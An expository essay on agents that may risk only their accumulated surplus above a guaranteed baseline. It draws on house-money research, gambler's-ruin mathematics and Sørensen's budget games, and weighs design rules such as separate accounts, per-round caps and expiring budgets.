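An agent that wants only to maximize its expected total reward should take any bet that adds to that total on average, however much it has already won. If it has won $G$ units and a bet would add $x$ on average, it can expect $G+x$ with the bet and $G$ without it, so it should bet whenever $x$ is positive. An agent that can risk only its surplus may have to act differently. For example, suppose a bet wins one unit if a forecast is right and loses one if it is wrong, and the agent thinks the forecast is 60% likely to be right. The bet is worth $0.6-0.4=0.2$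 units whatever the agent's surplus, but the agent must refuse it with a surplus of zero and may accept it after gaining one unit.

### The house money effect

Earlier results affect how people bet. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) used the term "house money effect" for people's greater willingness to take risks after a win, because gamblers seem to treat their winnings as the casino's money. In one problem, business students could accept or refuse an even chance of winning or losing $9. After a $30 win, 70% took the bet, compared with 40% after a $30 loss. But when offered a choice between a sure $10 and a one-third chance of winning $30, 60% of those who had lost $30 preferred the gamble. Winning would have brought them back to zero, and Thaler and Johnson called the appeal of this the break-even effect.

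Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, put the same problems to 504 Americans online, who only imagined the money. This time 28% took the $9 bet after a gain and 17% after a loss. The difference is statistically clear but much smaller than in the original study, and most people refused the bet either way. Everyone faced the bet after a gain or a loss, so the difference could come from caution after losses as much as from boldness after gains. The replication covered 17 problems about how people sort money into separate mental accounts. Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, counts 11 with support, three with mixed support and three with none.

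In *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013) asked students about an imaginary bet that could win or lose ¥100. Of those who imagined having just won ¥100, 51.6% would bet again, compared with 33.7% of those who imagined staking ¥100 of their own allowance. Either bet would leave the student with ¥200 or nothing, so a person who cares only about the final amount should make the same choice in both cases. An account that protects what the student had before gambling would permit the first bet and forbid the second.

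However, the account changes only what an agent is allowed to do, unlike the house money effect, which changes what people want to do. Winnings are still worth having, and when Peng and colleagues asked 40 other students to imagine winning ¥100 and then losing it, 35 expected to be unhappy.

Betting records show a similar pattern. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports that horse-race bettors made riskier bets after gains, mostly with their winnings, and played safe after losses. *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking Anomalies* (Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 4,000 online gamblers. Those of low socioeconomic status reduced their stakes after losses, while the others were more likely to continue gambling after both gains and losses. The University of Sydney's *Socioeconomic status and risk taking research summary* adds that stakes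 rose after wins in every group. *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds*, a news report on a February 2026 paper, says that Australian sports bettors' stakes were 41.1% higher on days after a win. Such records can't show whether winners care less about their winnings or have become more confident in their predictions.

### What a surplus can justify

One reply to the objection is that the agent must stay within a limit as well as maximize a total. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the forecast is 60% likely to be right, and neither may fall below the guaranteed total. Ana has no surplus and Ben has 5 units. They value the bet equally, but only Ben can take it, because his surplus would cover a loss and Ana would have a 40% chance of breaking the limit. Ana gives up 0.2 units on average by refusing. Her refusal is consistent, because she never thought the bet was bad,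 but justifying it still requires a reason for having the limit.

The reason may be solvency. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a shop that will earn another 10 units if it stays open, but a shop closes if its owner can't pay a debt. If Ana has no other money, the bet gives her a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40% chance of losing the shop, for an expected value of $0.6-4=-3.4$ units. Ben can cover the loss, so the bet is still worth 0.2 units to him. Even an agent that only maximizes its expected total should refuse in Ana's position and accept in Ben's, because the money it has now affects what it can earn later.

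But solvency depends on all the money an agent can use, from any source. If Ana had 20 units in savings, she could safely take the bet, yet a surplus-only account would still stop her. The limit for Zonlex, the fictional website company, has a similar weakness. If its usual page earns $50 a day, the company must average at least $45. That is stricter than necessary if its daily bills are $40, but if they are $48, the company could stay within the limit and still run out of cash.

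Limiting risks to accumulated surplus makes more sense when someone has promised a minimum result. Suppose Ana and Ben manage money for clients and have each promised at least what a savings account would have paid. Ana's client is level with the savings account and Ben's is 5 units ahead, so losing a 5-unit bet would break Ana's promise but not Ben's. The surplus determines how much each manager can lose without breaking the promise. Still, if Ben loses the 5 units, his client is 5 units poorer. A manager who becomes careless with a client's gains because the promise doesn't cover them is making the house money mistake of treating past gains as if losing them mattered less.

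The account also only limits how much can be bet and is never a reason to bet. If the forecast is only 40% likely to be right, Ben should refuse the bet as Ana does, even though his surplus would cover the loss.

Even a good bet may be worth refusing when the surplus is small. Suppose Ana now has 1 unit and Ben still has 5. Each bet stakes one unit, and today's forecast is 60% likely to be right while tomorrow's is 90% likely. If Ana bets today, she has a 40% chance of having nothing to stake tomorrow, so her expected gain over the two days is $0.2+0.6\times0.8=0.68$ units. If she waits, it is 0.8. Ben has enough to make both bets, so his expected gain is 1.0. Once there is a limit, the size of the surplus can change which permitted option is best, because losing it would rule out better bets later.

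### When larger stakes improve the odds

The size of a surplus also affects the risk of ruin. Li and Feldman asked about a business project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Suppose a company takes on such projects one after another for as long as it can cover the next loss. Its chance of eventually running out of money is 62% if it starts with $1 million, but less than 1% if it starts with $10 million.

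These projects are profitable on average, so a company can reduce its risk of ruin by keeping each one small compared with its reserves. If the odds are against an agent, small stakes can make ruin more likely. Sørensen (2012), in *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, considers two players who must repeat a game until one of them has all the money. If a player wins each round with probability $p$, stakes one coin a round and starts with $c$ of the $C$ coins, the chance of winning everything is

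$$\frac{\alpha^{c}-1}{\alpha^{C}-1},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Doubling the stake has the same effect as halving both amounts of money. The table gives the chance of winning everything for a player who starts with 10 of 20 coins.

| Coins staked per round | Wins 45% of rounds | Wins 55% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |

A weaker player does better with a single large bet than with many small ones, because over many rounds the disadvantage adds up until luck can hardly overcome it. Sørensen proved that doubling the stakes helps exactly when the value of the game is negative. The surplus account does the opposite, permitting less risk as losses reduce the budget.

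Sørensen also constructed a game in which the safe default is certain to lose. When the opponent has 100 moves, the default never wins a coin and loses one in 1% of rounds. Another strategy wins a coin in 49% of rounds and loses one in 51%, so its average loss is 0.02 coins a round instead of 0.01. However, a player who starts with 99 of the 100 coins has a 96% chance of winning them all with the second strategy and no chance with the default. (These figures use the probabilities in Sørensen's text because the printed payoffs, apparently by mistake, would make the second strategy break even.) The game has no gifts, so a player who could risk only surplus would follow the default until they had lost every coin. A seed of one coin would cover the second strategy's extra average loss for 100 rounds.

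To find good strategies for such contests, Sørensen replaces each payoff $x$ with $(\alpha^x-1)/\ln\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that the value of the game becomes zero. In Kuhn poker, $\alpha$ is about 1.062. For player 1, who is at a disadvantage, a win of two units then counts as 2.13 and a loss of two as 1.88, so player 1 should bluff with a Jack 37.6% of the time instead of 33.3%. With large amounts of money, ordinary equilibrium strategies left a gap of around 20 percentage points between the chance of winning that player 1's strategy guaranteed and the chance that player 2's strategy held player 1 to. The adjusted strategies reduced the gap to less than 3 points. The difference was smaller in a full-scale poker tournament, where Miltersen and Sørensen had earlier found that maximizing the chips won in each round was only slightly worse than maximizing the chance of winning the tournament.

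A player who wants to last as long as possible should do the opposite and bet small. Against an opponent with unlimited money, a player who wins 45% of rounds is certain to go broke eventually. A player who starts with 10 coins lasts 100 rounds on average when betting one coin a round, but only 10 rounds when betting ten. The best stake therefore depends on whether the player wants to win or to delay losing.

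### When a gain can't pay for a loss

In all these examples, a unit gained in one round can replace a unit lost in another. Economists see the house money effect as a mistake because a dollar won buys as much as a dollar earned. Many other gains and losses aren't interchangeable.

Suppose a new treatment gives nine patients an extra year of life each. A shared account then has a surplus of nine years, enough to try a second treatment that could shorten a tenth patient's life by nine years. If it does, the total is the same as under standard care. But the nine patients can't give their extra years to the tenth, who never agreed to bear a loss in exchange for their gains.

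Weighing money against injuries raises a further problem, because someone has to put a price on each injury. Suppose a delivery company has earned $50,000 more than usual by using faster routes. If it prices a broken leg at $10,000, the surplus covers five, but at $100,000 it doesn't cover one. The account provides no way to determine the right price. Whatever the price, the drivers also suffer the injuries while the company keeps the money.

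A large surplus can also permit a single loss that is much worse than many small ones. Suppose the system that controls a hospital's power supply has prevented 100 one-minute interruptions, and its surplus is measured in minutes. It could then risk one 100-minute interruption. If the hospital's batteries last five minutes, the short interruptions would have harmed nobody, but the long one could kill patients.

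### Separate accounts, caps and expiry

A designer can restrict how an agent uses its surplus in several ways. All of them keep the original guarantee, because they only remove choices that the account would have allowed. The table shows what an agent could lose after gaining one unit in each of 1,000 rounds, assuming no further gains.

| Rule | Largest single loss | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|
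| One shared account | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten separate accounts with equal gains | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 5 units per round | 5 | 1,000 |
| A tenth of the budget expires before each round | 9 | 9 |

Separate accounts prevent one person's gain from offsetting another's loss. But a patient who receives treatment only once has no past gains, so a surplus-only rule would never allow that patient a new treatment. The designer would have to grant a seed or an allowance, as Xu and colleagues did for each simulated patient. Ten accounts seeded with one unit each could lose 10 units in total, while a single shared account seeded with one unit could lose only one. A patient whose account is empty must also stay on the default, even when the other accounts are full. With separate accounts, the agent can still use data from one patient to treat another.

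With a cap of $c$ units, a departure's worst-case loss can be at most the smaller of $B_t$ and $c$. The budget still applies, unlike under the per-hand limits in the poker section, so losses reduce what the agent can risk later. With a cap of 5, the agent in the table could still lose all 1,000 units, but only over 200 rounds or more, which gives someone time to notice and stop it. The cap also rules out any departure that can't be divided into small enough steps. If replacing a factory's furnace could lose 20 units, an agent with a cap of 5 could never do it, however much it had gained.

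Expiry protects most of the past gains. If a tenth of the budget expires before each round and the agent gains one unit a round, the amount it can risk levels off at 9 units, so it could never save enough for a trial that might lose 10. Expiry can also encourage poor bets. If Ana's one unit expired overnight, she could no longer wait for the forecast that is 90% likely to be right, and she would do best to bet on today's weaker one.

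Alternatively, the agent can hand its surplus over to the person it works for, who then keeps the gain whatever happens next. This may also make people more careful. *Closing a mental account* describes experiments in which participants took more risk while their earlier gains or losses were still on paper than after those gains or losses were settled. The effect appeared only in lotteries with a small chance of a large prize.

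None of these rules suits harms that no gain could make up for. A designer can set a separate limit on such harms that stays the same however large the surplus, like Moldovan and Abbeel's minimum chance of getting home safely.
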